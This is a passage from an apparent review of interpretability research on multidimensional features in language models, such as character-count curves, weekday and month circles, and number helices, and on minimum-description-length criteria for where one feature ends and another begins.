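The weekday has no value between Monday and Tuesday unless the model adds one, so a feature with many closely spaced values is a fairer test of whether a curve can be a single feature. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied such a feature in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* by examining how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens and can't see the page, so it has to work out how many characters are in the current line, compare this count with the width of earlier lines, and determine whether the next word will fit.

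They first looked for the count with a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that covers several layers at once. Ten of its latents responded to the number of characters since the last line break. For example, one was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. The ranges were wider at higher counts, and for most counts, two latents were active together.

Gurnee and colleagues then averaged the layer-2 activation vectors for each count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among the 150 averages, which formed a single twisting curve. A dot product with one direction predicted the count with an R² of 0.985. That result alone would have made the count look like an ordinary one-dimensional feature.

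The ten latents and the curve describe the same part of the activation vector. Suppose one latent with direction d₁ peaks at 45 characters, the next, with direction d₂, peaks at 55, and each fades out as the other reaches its peak. The part of the activation vector that represents the count is then

z₁d₁ + z₂d₂.

At 45 characters only z₁ is above zero, at 50 z₁ and z₂ are about equal, and at 55 only z₂ is above zero. As the count rises, the vector turns from d₁ towards d₂. To go from latents to the curve, one adds up the active directions. The direction of the sum gives the count, and its length reflects how confident the estimate is. To go from the curve to latents, one divides the curve into overlapping ranges and records how far each point lies into the ranges around it. In Haiku, the curve rebuilt from the ten latents ran close to the 150 averages, with slight kinks at the latents' own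 directions.

Describing the curve and describing the latents give the same information, apart from small reconstruction errors, but the latents take more detail to describe. Gurnee and colleagues say that the latents "shatter the model into many pieces", and call the extra detail a complexity tax. Yet they needed the latents to find the curve. Their first attempts without them failed because they did not know which quantities to look for, or at which tokens. Dictionaries of different sizes divided the curve into similar ranges, so the endlessly finer tiling that Michaud and colleagues feared did not appear here.

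Gurnee and colleagues ran two interventions to test whether the model uses the subspace. First, they removed the subspace from one early layer, which greatly worsened the model's predictions where the next token was a line break but had little effect elsewhere. Second, they changed the model's character count in a text where the current line had 42 characters and the next word, "aluminum", was too long to fit. They subtracted the average activation vector for the original count and added the average for another count. Changing only the six-dimensional part, in three early layers and at the last two tokens, was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

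The curve also made it easier to understand a later step, in which certain attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, compare the current count with the line width. Each head multiplies the two activation vectors by matrices and takes the dot product of the results. The matrices turn the count curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width, which makes the dot product large whenever the line is nearly full, whatever its width. Several heads use different offsets, because one head alone would respond similarly to 5 and 17 remaining characters. In terms of latents, the same operation is a long table of interactions between count latents and width latents.

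This could not work if the model stored the count on a single straight line. The dot product of two one-dimensional values is just their product, which keeps growing with the count and does not peak near the end of the line of text. The straight line would also have to be very long to keep 150 counts apart. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would separate them but use 150 dimensions. A curve that bends through only six dimensions keeps neighbouring counts similar and distant ones distinguishable. However, not every computation needs the curve. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad et al., 2026) found that Qwen2.5-7B compares two numbers using a single direction for each, although the numbers also lie on a curve.

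The character count is also discrete, since no line contains 42.5 characters. It is a better candidate for a near-continuous feature because its values lie close together relative to the precision of the representation. A classifier that read the count from Haiku's activation vectors was typically wrong by about five characters, five times the step between neighbouring values, so neighbouring counts blur into each other. For weekdays in natural text, the scatter left after removing the effect of context was only about a quarter of the step between neighbouring days, so the days form separate clusters. These are different measures of error, but the contrast is large.

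The points between two latents also have a known meaning in the line-breaking case. Text regularly produces a count of 50, halfway between latents that peak at 45 and 55, and at that count the next word either fits or doesn't. An error of one character usually does no harm, unlike an error of one day, which gives a different day. But the interventions inserted only averages from real counts, and nobody has yet measured the Jacobian along the counting curve to see whether the model's sensitivity stays even between one count and the next.

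## Whether the network computes with the feature

Researchers make three different claims about shapes like the weekday circle. The first is that activation vectors lie on the shape when plotted along suitable directions. The second is that researchers can decode the day from an input's activation vector, using a formula fitted to other inputs. The third, and the only one about the network's own computation, is that the network uses the shape, so its output depends on the vectors' coordinates along those directions.

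A network can also use a shape in more than one way. To answer "What day is two days after Monday?", it might read the weekday plane only to identify the starting day, then do the addition elsewhere. Or it might add within the plane, by rotating Monday's point two sevenths of the way around a circle. Moving the point would change the answer in either case.

### Weekday and month arithmetic

Engels and colleagues tested whether the network uses the feature with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is", each after a short introductory sentence. They paired every starting day or month with every interval up to a full cycle, which gave 49 questions about days and 144 about months.

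| Model | Days correct (of 49) | Months correct (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| GPT-2 small | 8 | 10 |
| Random guessing (expected) | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 has both circles but does no better than guessing on the arithmetic, so having a circle is not enough to do it. The other two models do much better, but both fail when the same kind of sum is written as "5 + 3 (mod 7)".

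The intervention on Mistral and Llama had three steps:

1. Take the activation vectors at the token for the starting day and keep their first five principal components.
2. Fit a matrix that maps these five numbers as closely as possible to (cos(2πn/7), sin(2πn/7)), where n is the number of the day. For months, replace 7 with 12.
3. Move the vector's two circle coordinates to the ideal point for a different day, and set everything outside the plane to its average over all the prompts.

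Engels and colleagues did this for every possible change of starting point, which made 294 interventions for days and 1,584 for months. They measured the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the answer the new starting point should give. For comparison, they replaced the whole activation vector with one from a prompt with the new starting point, replaced only the five principal components, or replaced the whole vector with the average.

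In the early layers, changing the circle coordinates had almost as much effect as replacing the whole vector, and usually more than replacing the five components. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the last token. The five components contain the circle's plane, so they carry at least as much information about the day as the circle does. But the comparison with them is not quite fair, because replacing them left the rest of the vector unchanged, and the rest probably still represented the original day. If so, the models also use information about the day from outside these five dimensions.

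The fitting procedure might have picked a plane that works only for these prompts, so Engels and colleagues repeated the experiment at Mistral's layer 8 with the plane they had found by clustering SAE latents. The average logit difference was −2.01, compared with −2.58 for the fitted plane (a more negative number means a stronger shift to the new answer). When they used each layer-8 plane at layer 6, the SAE plane gave −2.32, while the fitted plane gave 0.03, which favors neither answer to any real degree. The SAE plane may therefore be closer to what the model uses, even though its effect at layer 8 was weaker.

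Researchers also moved the activation vector to points throughout the circle's plane, at up to twice the circle's radius. When they did this at layer 5 of Mistral, the model's answer depended mainly on the angle. This is evidence that later layers respond to both coordinates. For instance, Tuesday at radius 1 and Wednesday at radius 0.8 both have a vertical coordinate of 0.78, so a network that used only that coordinate could not distinguish them.

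These experiments show that the two coordinates together are enough to determine which day the later layers start from. They do not show that the plane is indivisible, because later layers could instead take seven separate dot products, one with each day's direction, and the largest would also depend only on the angle. Nor do they show that the plane is necessary, because averaging out everything else removes any other representation of the day that later layers might have used. They also do not show where the addition takes place.

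### How patching a subspace can mislead

Patching means replacing part of a network's activations with values from another input. Patching a subspace is harder to interpret than patching a whole activation vector, because the subspace may carry information besides the feature. A subspace that represents the weekday, for example, may also carry information about how likely the text is to continue with a date. Copying the component from another prompt then transfers both, and the experimenter may attribute the whole effect to the weekday. Engels and colleagues partly avoid this by inserting an ideal point for the day, which contains nothing else about the second prompt.

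A patch can also activate a pathway that is normally inactive. Suppose an activation vector has two coordinates. The first is 1 for Monday and −1 for Friday, but no later layer uses it. Later layers use the second, but it is zero on every ordinary input. The table shows the results of patching parts of a Monday vector, (1, 0), into a Friday vector, (−1, 0).

| Part replaced | Patched vector | Does the output change? |
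|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | (1, 0) | No |
| Second coordinate | (−1, 0) | No |
| Whole vector | (1, 0) | No |
| Component along the diagonal (0.71, 0.71) | (0, 1) | Yes |

Monday's component along the diagonal is 0.71 and Friday's is −0.71. The patch therefore moves the activation 1.41 along the diagonal, which adds (1, 1) and raises the second coordinate from zero to one. The diagonal separates the days perfectly and patching it changes the output, yet this network never uses the day. A method that searches for the subspace with the largest effect could easily choose this diagonal.

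A subspace is suspect if patching it has a larger effect than patching the whole vector, as it does here. Researchers can also separately patch the part of the subspace that later weights read and the part they don't, and check whether the patched vector resembles any that real inputs produce. A random change of equal length, which Gupta and colleagues included when they steered around the weekday ring, shows how much of an effect comes from the size of the change alone. A stronger test is to try the subspace on a task that wasn't used to choose it, because an accidental pathway is less likely to produce the right answer there. Ablating the subspace shows whether the network depends on it.

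The weekday plane does well on the first control because its effect was close to that of the whole vector. It does less well on realism because no real prompt produces an activation vector with everything outside the plane set to the average.

### Modular addition in a small transformer

The clearest case of a network computing with circles is a small transformer trained only on modular addition. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. The transformer first memorised the 30% of pairs it was trained on, and only much later began to answer the remaining pairs correctly.

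The trained network represents a number a by the cosine and sine of an angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k. It then combines two such points using

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb),

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb).

Adding the numbers has become adding the angles, and any full turns drop out automatically. To score a possible answer c, the network computes

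cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc),

which is largest when c equals the sum, apart from full turns.

The same method works for days of the week, with 7 in place of 113. To find the day four days after Saturday, number the days from Monday = 0, so that a = 5 and b = 4, and let k = 1. Saturday is then at (−0.22, −0.97), and a shift of four days is at (−0.90, −0.43). The identities give

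cosine: (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22,

sine: (−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43) = 0.97.

This is the point for day 2, Wednesday. Wednesday gets a score of 1.00, Tuesday and Thursday each get 0.62, and the other days get negative scores.

With 113 numbers on one circle, the correct answer would score 1.000 and its neighbour 0.998. The network instead added the scores from five circles, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the correct answer would score 5 and its neighbour −1.97.

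Nanda and colleagues checked this account against the weights as well as the activations. The matrix from the neurons to the logits had almost exactly ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each circle. Keeping only these directions of the neurons' activations halved the prediction error, while removing them made the error worse than that of a uniform guess. Prieto and colleagues found a similar pattern at the input of a simplified version. Replacing more than 90% of the embedding dimensions with their averages, so that only the circles remained, reduced accuracy from 100% to 94%. Removing the circles reduced it to 3%.

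The identities also give a reason to treat each plane as a unit. Both the cosine and the sine of the sum depend on the cosine and sine of each input, so a network that lost either coordinate could not compute either one. Different circles hardly interact before their scores are added. Of the 512 neurons, 433 mostly followed a single frequency, and the neurons of each frequency wrote to the logits almost entirely through that frequency's cosine and sine.

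This boundary differs from the statistical one. Because 113 is prime, each of the five circles alone identifies the input and so determines the other four. The separability test of Engels and colleagues would therefore treat all ten dimensions as one feature, whereas the network's operations divide them into five planes.

Even so, a circular feature does not determine which algorithm the network uses. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes earlier evidence that networks can learn qualitatively different mechanisms for modular addition depending on their training settings.

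Networks may also use a circle that the usual analysis does not reveal. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) studies modular multiplication, where researchers had found no simple pattern of frequencies. The pattern appears when the numbers are ordered by exponent instead of by size, because the network turns multiplication into addition around a circle in that order. With 7 as the modulus, for example, the powers of 3 run 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and then repeat. Multiplying 2 by 4 means adding their exponents, which are also 2 and 4. The sum is 6, a full turn back to 1, which is the remainder when 8 is divided by 7.

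### The number helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for a similar algorithm in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, which all learned arithmetic from general text. The models correctly answered 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0%, respectively, of sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

They describe the activation vector for a number a as a matrix multiplied by the list

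a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …

with a cosine and a sine for each of the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. A straight line combined with one circle makes an ordinary helix, so they call the whole shape a generalised helix. The period of 10 tracks the last digit, and the period of 2 tracks whether the number is even.

To test whether the models use the helix, they ran a sum with the wrong first number and inserted the fitted helix vector for the right one. The table shows how much each method raised the correct answer's logit in GPT-J, at the layer where it worked best. The principal components and the polynomial have the same number of terms as the helix.

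| Task | Whole vector | Principal components | Helix | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 2.93 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.84 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 4.55 |

For addition, the helix recovered 86% of the effect of the whole vector. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the helix's flexibility alone does not explain the result. Ablating the helix's dimensions harmed addition about as much as ablating the whole vector, which is evidence that those dimensions are necessary for addition. The weekday experiments lacked evidence of this kind.

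On multiplication and division, however, the helix did worse than principal components, which suggests that these tasks use additional structure in the model's representation of numbers. A subspace that contains nearly everything one computation uses may therefore contain only part of what another uses.

Kantamneni and Tegmark also traced the helix through GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices of both numbers to the last token. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers convert it into logits. They could not isolate the step that combines the two helices, but they suspect the model uses the trigonometric identities, as the small transformer does. So there is good evidence that these models use the helix to add, but less evidence about how they do it.

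### A month circle that does not do the sum

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B adds months using the same mechanism as for ordinary sums, rather than by moving around its circle of months. Asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February.

They first trained a method to find subspaces they could replace to make the model act as if the starting month, the interval or the answer had changed. At the last token, they could change the starting month and the interval separately until just before the neurons of layer 18. Immediately after those neurons, replacing the starting month stopped working reliably, while replacing the answer worked almost perfectly. They then looked for circles and found one at the month's own token throughout the model. At the last token, they couldn't reliably detect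 a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, well after the model had combined the two inputs.

An experiment by Feucht and colleagues is more convincing than a search for subspaces with an effect, which is open to the idle-pathway problem. They patched activations from questions about months into ordinary sums. If the model had already reduced the sum to a position on a circle of twelve, 9 and 21 would be the same point, since both correspond to September. Instead, the patched model output different numbers for them. It gave the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, counting those where it added an extra 100, and never gave a month. Patching in the other direction, from 6 + 8 into a question about months, made the model answer February. Patches in this direction produced the predicted answer at least 40% of the time for each of months, days and hours.

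A patch can be incomplete. When Feucht and colleagues patched activations from questions about months into an ordinary sum, the model sometimes answered 114 instead of 14. They suggest that these activations never had to represent the hundreds digit, because questions about months never involve sums over 100.

The model's mistakes fit the same account. It answered every month question correctly when the sum stayed within the calendar year, but its accuracy was about 68% when the sum was between 12 and 24. A rotation would work equally well across the boundary between December and January. Patching also revealed the correct sum for 63% of the month questions that the model answered wrongly. For example, it revealed the number 30 after the model failed to name the month twenty months after October.

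Layer 18 does compute with circles, but their periods are 2, 5, 10 and other divisors or multiples of ten, as in the number helix. Feucht and colleagues traced most of the layer's computation to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer. Setting these neurons to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%. Accuracy was 86% when they kept these neurons and removed all the others in the layer.

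Each of these neurons multiplies two readings of the activation vector. On questions about days, months and hours, about 17 of the 28 read the starting point with one factor and the interval with the other. The trigonometric identities require such products, so this result partly fills the gap that Kantamneni and Tegmark left.

The two weekday studies are compatible, even though Engels and colleagues suggested that the models might be adding on the circle. Their intervention changed the starting day in early layers, before the model had added anything. That circle could help the model identify August as month 8, and another could help it name February at the end, without either taking part in the addition. Feucht and colleagues did not work out how the model does the final conversion. They also studied only one model, and Mistral may work differently.

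### Circles from the statistics of text

If Llama does not add with the month circle, the circle needs another explanation. Karkada and colleagues derive the circle from the symmetry in how often months occur together. They start from a table with one row and one column for each month. Each entry measures how much more often two months occur near each other than chance would predict. Because of the symmetry, every row is the row above it shifted by one place.

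A word-embedding model learns the strongest patterns in this table, which are its eigenvectors, the patterns that multiplication by the table only rescales. For a table of this shifted form, they are waves around the year:

cos(2πnm/12) and sin(2πnm/12),

where m is the number of the month and n is how many times the wave repeats in a year. When the association between months fades exponentially with the interval, the wave with n = 1 is the strongest. Its cosine and sine place the twelve months around a circle. With a decay length of three months, this pair has about three times the variance of the pair with n = 2. The weaker waves bend the circle into further dimensions.

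A word-embedding model has no later layers that could add months, so its circle cannot be there to support arithmetic.

Prieto and colleagues show that whether features form a circle also depends on how many dimensions the network has. They trained autoencoders with different numbers of dimensions on the same twelve artificial features, which had a cyclic pattern of correlations. The features formed a circle with fewer than six dimensions, opposite pairs with six to ten, and perpendicular directions with twelve.

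In an autoencoder for Wikipedia text, the directions for "December" and "Christmas" overlapped, so when the two words occurred together, part of the signal for "December" helped to reconstruct "Christmas". When all twelve months were present, their contributions nearly cancelled. The circular arrangement of the months thus improved reconstruction, although the network did no calendar arithmetic. A circular feature can therefore be useful to a network without being used for the computation a researcher has in mind.

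They suggest checking whether a shape matches the pattern in which its values occur together in the data. Modular addition has no such pattern, because each pair of numbers occurs only once, so the circles must come from the task. The same was true of a small network they trained to predict the direction from one American city to another. It learned a two-dimensional map of 1,000 cities, and a decoder could locate cities it had not been fitted on. Keeping only the map's two dimensions reduced accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing them reduced it to 22%.

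The question is less informative for months and weekdays. Their names do occur together in a cyclic pattern, so their circles could have either origin.

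## Drawing the boundary by the shortest description of activations

Statistical tests, clusters of latents and interventions can give different boundaries for the same feature. Some researchers propose choosing the division into features that gives the shortest description of the activation vectors, measured in bits. Under this proposal, two dimensions belong to the same feature if describing them jointly takes fewer bits than describing them separately.

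### A sender and a receiver

The proposal applies the minimum description length (MDL) principle, which statisticians use to choose between explanations of data. Imagine a sender who has N activation vectors and a receiver who must rebuild them to within an agreed error. The sender transmits a dictionary once. For each vector, the sender then transmits a message that lists the active entries and their values. The total cost is

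total bits = dictionary + N × average message.

Specifying one of n equally likely options takes log₂ n bits. If some options are more common, the sender can give them shorter codes, and an option with probability p then takes about log₂(1/p) bits. A richer dictionary takes more bits to describe but usually shortens the messages, so it makes sense to minimise the combined length of the dictionary and messages rather than either alone. If no error were allowed, the sender would have to transmit every digit of every activation, including the noise.

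This gives a rule for grouping dimensions. The average cost of the best code for a is its entropy, H(a). Coding a and b separately costs H(a) + H(b), while coding them together costs H(a, b). The difference,

H(a) + H(b) − H(a, b) = I(a; b),

is the mutual information that Engels and colleagues use in their separability index. For the seven evenly spaced days, the two coordinates cost 4.76 bits when coded separately, while a joint code needs only the 2.81 bits that name the day.

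A joint code needs a longer dictionary, because the sender also has to state how a and b go together. But the dictionary is sent only once, while the saving recurs with every message. In the earlier example of place names, north/south and east/west shared only 0.0074 bits. Coding them together requires one more probability, which takes about ½ log₂ N bits to state, by a standard estimate. The joint code is therefore shorter once the data contain more than about 630 places. MDL removes the need to choose a threshold for separability, but the threshold it supplies falls as the data grow, so with enough data even a slight dependence would merge two features.

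### An invented example: coding a weekday

Suppose a dictionary has 16,384 entries, so a fixed-length index takes 14 bits. A direction has 768 numbers of 8 bits each, or 6,144 bits in total. The strength of the weekday takes the same number of bits in every version, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

The sender could give each day its own entry. Each message is then a 14-bit index, and the seven directions take up 43,008 bits. Or the sender could use one planar entry with two directions, which takes up 12,288 bits, and add log₂ 7 (about 2.8) bits to each message for the angle. The planar dictionary is 30,720 bits smaller, but each weekday takes about 2.8 more bits to send, so the planar code is shorter overall until the data contain about 10,900 weekdays.

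If the receiver needs the angle to 6 bits, there are 64 possible positions. Giving each position a separate entry then takes 64 directions, while the planar code still takes two. The planar code gives the shorter description until about 63,500 weekdays have been encoded.

| Code | Dictionary (bits) | Message with fixed-length index | Message with efficient index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven separate entries | 43,008 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
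| One plane and one of 7 angles | 12,288 | 16.8 | 14.0 |
| 64 separate entries | 393,216 | 14.0 | 17.2 |
| One plane and one of 64 angles | 12,288 | 20.0 | 17.2 |

The last column shows that separate entries have an advantage only because the index has a fixed length. If each day accounts for one in 16,384 uses of the dictionary, the planar entry accounts for seven in 16,384. An efficient code gives the planar entry an index of 11.2 bits, which saves exactly the 2.8 bits needed for the angle. The messages are then equally long, so the planar code is shorter overall because of its smaller dictionary, however much data the sender transmits.

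If the seven days had perpendicular directions, a plane could not reproduce them accurately. One seven-dimensional entry would need the same seven directions as seven separate entries, and with an efficient index the messages would be equally long, so we could not use description length to choose between one feature and seven. Description length also doesn't determine whether the weekday has seven positions or 64, because that depends on the permitted error.

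### Judging sparse autoencoders by their messages

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, apply the principle to SAEs. The sender transmits the latents' strengths and the receiver's decoder turns them back into an activation vector. Among SAEs whose error stays below a tolerance ε, they choose the one with the shortest description:

MDL_ε(x) = min DL(SAE), subject to Loss(x, x̂) < ε.

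The loss can be either the reconstruction error or the change in the language model's prediction error. They drop the cost of the decoder from their calculations, since it becomes negligible per message when there is a lot of data. If L₀ latents are active out of D, and each strength takes B bits, a message costs at most about

L₀ × (B + log₂ D) bits.

They compare a published SAE for GPT-2 small with two extremes, using 7 bits for each activation strength. The dense extreme transmits all 768 activations directly. The one-hot extreme has a separate entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens.

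| Code | Active entries | Dictionary size | Bits per token, as published |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
| Dense | 768 | none needed | 5,376 |
| One-hot | 1 | 50,257¹²⁸ | 13,993 |

The last figure multiplies the 1,999 bits of the index by the 7 bits of the strength. The paper's own formula adds them, giving 2,006 bits. With that correction, the SAE still has the shortest messages, but by a much smaller margin, and the dense code becomes the worst of the three. The comparison also favours the SAE because its reconstructions capture only 93% of the variance, while the other two codes lose almost nothing. On the other hand, the code with the 1,999-bit index needs a dictionary of about 10⁶⁰² entries, which would be absurd if the comparison counted the dictionary's size.

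Ayonrinde and colleagues also compared SAEs of different widths on images of handwritten digits, at equal reconstruction error. Latents resembled whole digits from the dataset in the widest SAEs and dots or small fragments in the narrowest. An SAE of intermediate width gave the shortest description, and its latents resembled pen strokes that were used for several digits.

A short code can still be unreadable, so they also require independent additivity, which means that the explanation of several features together must be the sum of their separate explanations. Without it, a person would have to consider every combination of features. The condition allows dimensions to interact within a group but not across groups, so a subspace or a small tree of related latents can count as one multidimensional feature.

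### When splitting a feature shortens the message

An SAE can represent two on/off properties, A and B, with two latents, or with three latents for "A only", "B only" and "both". The three-latent version always has fewer active latents on average, so a pure preference for sparsity favours splitting. Ayonrinde and colleagues point out that the three-latent description of the activations is sometimes longer.

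Suppose A and B each occur on 10% of inputs. Encoding them with one latent each takes 0.94 bits per input. Splitting them into three latents, for A alone, B alone, and both together, takes slightly more, 0.95 bits, if A and B are independent and so occur together on 1% of inputs. If they occur together on 8% of inputs, the split latents need only 0.69 bits. Splitting starts to give the shorter description when A and B occur together on about 2.5% of inputs, where their correlation is only 0.16. Minimizing description length therefore prevents splitting only when the properties are nearly independent.

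When features form a hierarchy, such as birds within animals, the sender can first transmit whether an animal is present and, only if one is, whether it is a bird. This always takes fewer bits than separate latents for "bird" and "other animal", although more latents are active on average. The difference can be tiny. If 10% of inputs mention animals and half of those animals are birds, the description length falls from 0.573 to 0.569 bits.

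### Longer codes for blocks and curves

Fel and colleagues extended this accounting to find the best block size for DINOv3. They added up the bits needed to specify which blocks are active, the coordinates within them, and the remaining error, plus a share of the bits for the dictionary. Most of the advantage of blocks comes from needing fewer bits to specify what is active. Choosing 16 of 4,096 four-dimensional blocks takes about 148 bits, while choosing 64 of 16,384 separate latents takes about 600, although both choices activate 64 directions. Larger blocks reduce the remaining error but add coordinates to the description of each activation.

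Fel and colleagues set the permitted error by degrading the activation vectors and testing them on three tasks. Classifying images and dividing them into regions tolerated a loss of about 20% of the variance, but estimating depth tolerated only about 10%. The best block size also depended on the type of dictionary: about three dimensions when the directions within each block had to be perpendicular, and one to three when they didn't. The minima in description length were shallow, and the researchers trust only the general advantage of moderate blocks over single directions, not any exact size.

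*Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features* (2026) applied the same accounting to models that predict driving scenes. Four-dimensional blocks gave the shortest description at all four permitted errors, from 1% to 20%, and in all 216 variations of the other assumptions, which makes the result more stable than the one for DINOv3. But this shows only that the choice of four dimensions is robust within this accounting, which assumes that features are flat blocks of equal size.

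Some dictionaries allow curved shapes. Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, use latents that are quadratic functions of the activation vector, so one latent can respond to a region shaped like an ellipsoid. They argue that the description length has to include the complexity of the permitted shapes as well as the strengths. Otherwise, a single winding curve could pass close to every activation vector, and each message would only need to give a position along it. Polynomials have a fixed number of coefficients, so their length is fixed before anyone looks at the data. Autoencoders with different assumptions about shape learned different entries but recovered the same subspace of the input, which suggests that a subspace may be easier to identify than its division into entries.

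The length of a description also depends on what the receiver already knows. "Seven points evenly spaced on a circle" is short only if the code has a term for "circle". In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) accept that an explanation's complexity is relative to the interpreter's goals and abilities. They therefore set a required accuracy and look for the least complex explanation that meets it. They also require each part of the explanation to reproduce the corresponding part of the model, so an explanation that reached the right outputs by the wrong steps would fail.

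Even with an agreed code, the shortest explanation may not be the most interpretable. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, study artificial data made from known, perpendicular concepts. They measure the length of a message by its number of active latents. If each latent stands for just one concept, then under their simplifying assumptions

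average squared error + average active latents = average number of concepts present.

With three concepts present on average and two active latents, the error is therefore 1. An SAE can lower this error by giving one latent to two concepts that usually occur together. Requiring one concept per latent can never lower the error at a given description length and often raises it, by an amount that depends on how often concepts occur together in the data. A short code may therefore merge concepts that a person, or the network, would treat as separate.

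### What a list of directions leaves unexplained

Even if an SAE worked perfectly and a researcher could describe in words exactly when each latent is active, the descriptions would leave out how the latents' directions are arranged, which may matter to later layers. Someone who had only the descriptions could build a new activation space with the same latents in random directions. The Tuesday latent would still be active on the right words, but the days of the week would no longer form a circle. Adding the decoder matrix to the descriptions would restore the circle, but only as thousands of unexplained numbers.

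Description length offers a partial answer. In the invented example, seven unrelated directions take 43,008 bits, and a plane with seven angles needs less than a third of that, so a regular arrangement shortens the dictionary. But Ayonrinde and colleagues drop the dictionary term when there is a lot of data, and without it the separate and planar codes are equally long. A criterion that counts only bits gives almost no weight to the calendar order, which is the most striking part of the weekday result. The receiver can rebuild every vector without knowing which point is Tuesday, and assigning the seven names to the seven points takes at most log₂ 5,040, or 12.3 bits, once.

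A second difficulty is that several descriptions of the same activations can be useful. Suppose a network sorts twenty images of coloured shapes, five each of blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles. One could describe its activations with two dense features (colour and shape), four sparse features (one for each kind of object), or twenty very sparse features (one for each image). If the four kinds are all that matters, the first two descriptions need 2 bits per image and the third needs log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits. The first description is preferable to the second because it has a smaller dictionary.

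But the images also differ in texture and other details. If the permitted error is too small to ignore these, the shorter dictionaries need long corrections in every message, and twenty memorised entries may give a shorter total description. Testing on new images would count against memorisation, because none of the twenty entries would fit them exactly. Yet if the network had memorised the images, a list of twenty would be the accurate account. A tester who wants to check the network's behaviour case by case might prefer the four kinds, even if the network computes with colour and shape. Description length gives one answer for each permitted error and dataset, but which error and dataset to choose depends on what the description is for.

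### Structure in the data or in the network

*Activation space interpretability may be doomed* makes a more basic objection. It suggests defining features of the activations, as opposed to features of the model, by the division that gives the activation vectors their shortest description. On this view, even a perfect search for that description could return the wrong boundaries for the model's features.

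According to the essay's example of coloured shapes, four latents for the four kinds of object have a shorter description than separate latents for colour and shape. By the upper bound of Ayonrinde and colleagues, with 7-bit strengths, one active latent out of four takes 9 bits and two take 18. But an efficient code needs 2 bits either to name one of four equally common objects or to name a colour and a shape, at 1 bit each. The preference for whole objects therefore comes from how the bits are counted. It also reverses in larger cases. If an input contains three properties of one kind and three of another, separate latents need six active entries, while latents for every pair need nine.

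The objection is sound when the data are uneven. In the earlier skewed sample, made up mostly of blue squares and red circles, coding colour and shape separately still takes 2 bits, but coding them jointly takes only 1.47. With enough data, the plane is therefore a single feature in the shortest description, even though later layers still read colour and shape separately.

Another example is a layer that computes x². Each of its ten neurons applies a ReLU to a multiple of x plus a constant, and the next layer reads one weighted sum of the ten activations, which approximates x². Only one direction in this ten-dimensional space matters to the rest of the network. But x determines all ten activations, so a short code for them would transmit x. The code would not identify the direction that the next layer reads, because the next layer's weights determine that direction.

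Some evidence also suggests that readable structure can exist without learned computation. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that scores of how well a written explanation matches a latent's activity don't separate trained networks from random ones. Even a random network's activations are computed from text, which has plenty of structure of its own.

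One reply is to let the sender make any error that leaves the network's predictions nearly unchanged, as Ayonrinde and colleagues allow. Information that the network ignores then no longer adds to the description's length. In the second example, the sender could transmit x² instead of x. This works well for unused structure, but it doesn't help with the uneven shapes, where both codes rebuild the same activation vectors and so have the same effect on the output. In that case, the permitted error determines what the description must preserve, but not how to divide it.

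Readers of the essay raised two other replies. The first is that steering or ablation can reveal a feature the network doesn't use, though it may not distinguish a true feature from a nearby direction. The second is that an imperfect division may still be useful. Someone who finds latents for "red square" and "red circle" can add their effects to get the effect of "red", and has at least learned that the network represents these concepts. One author answered that one could defend the individual neurons in the same way, since they also contain everything needed to reconstruct the features. A decomposition is supposed to work out the right combinations from the later computation. The second reply is a good defence of SAEs for monitoring or exploration, where readable concepts may be enough, but accepting it means giving up the claim that SAEs find the network's own boundaries.

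A third possibility is to keep the preference for short descriptions but change what they describe. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) distinguishes short descriptions of activations, of the weights in use on an input, and of the computation itself, and warns that a description can be short in one of these senses but not another. The essay suggests drawing a graph of how features affect later features and choosing the division that makes the graph simplest. In the coloured shapes example, if one later unit depends on colour and another on shape, two separate features need one connection each. Four features for whole objects need eight connections in total, because each unit must receive all four. These counts don't depend on how often blue squares occur in the data.

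## Drawing the boundary by the shortest description of the network's operations

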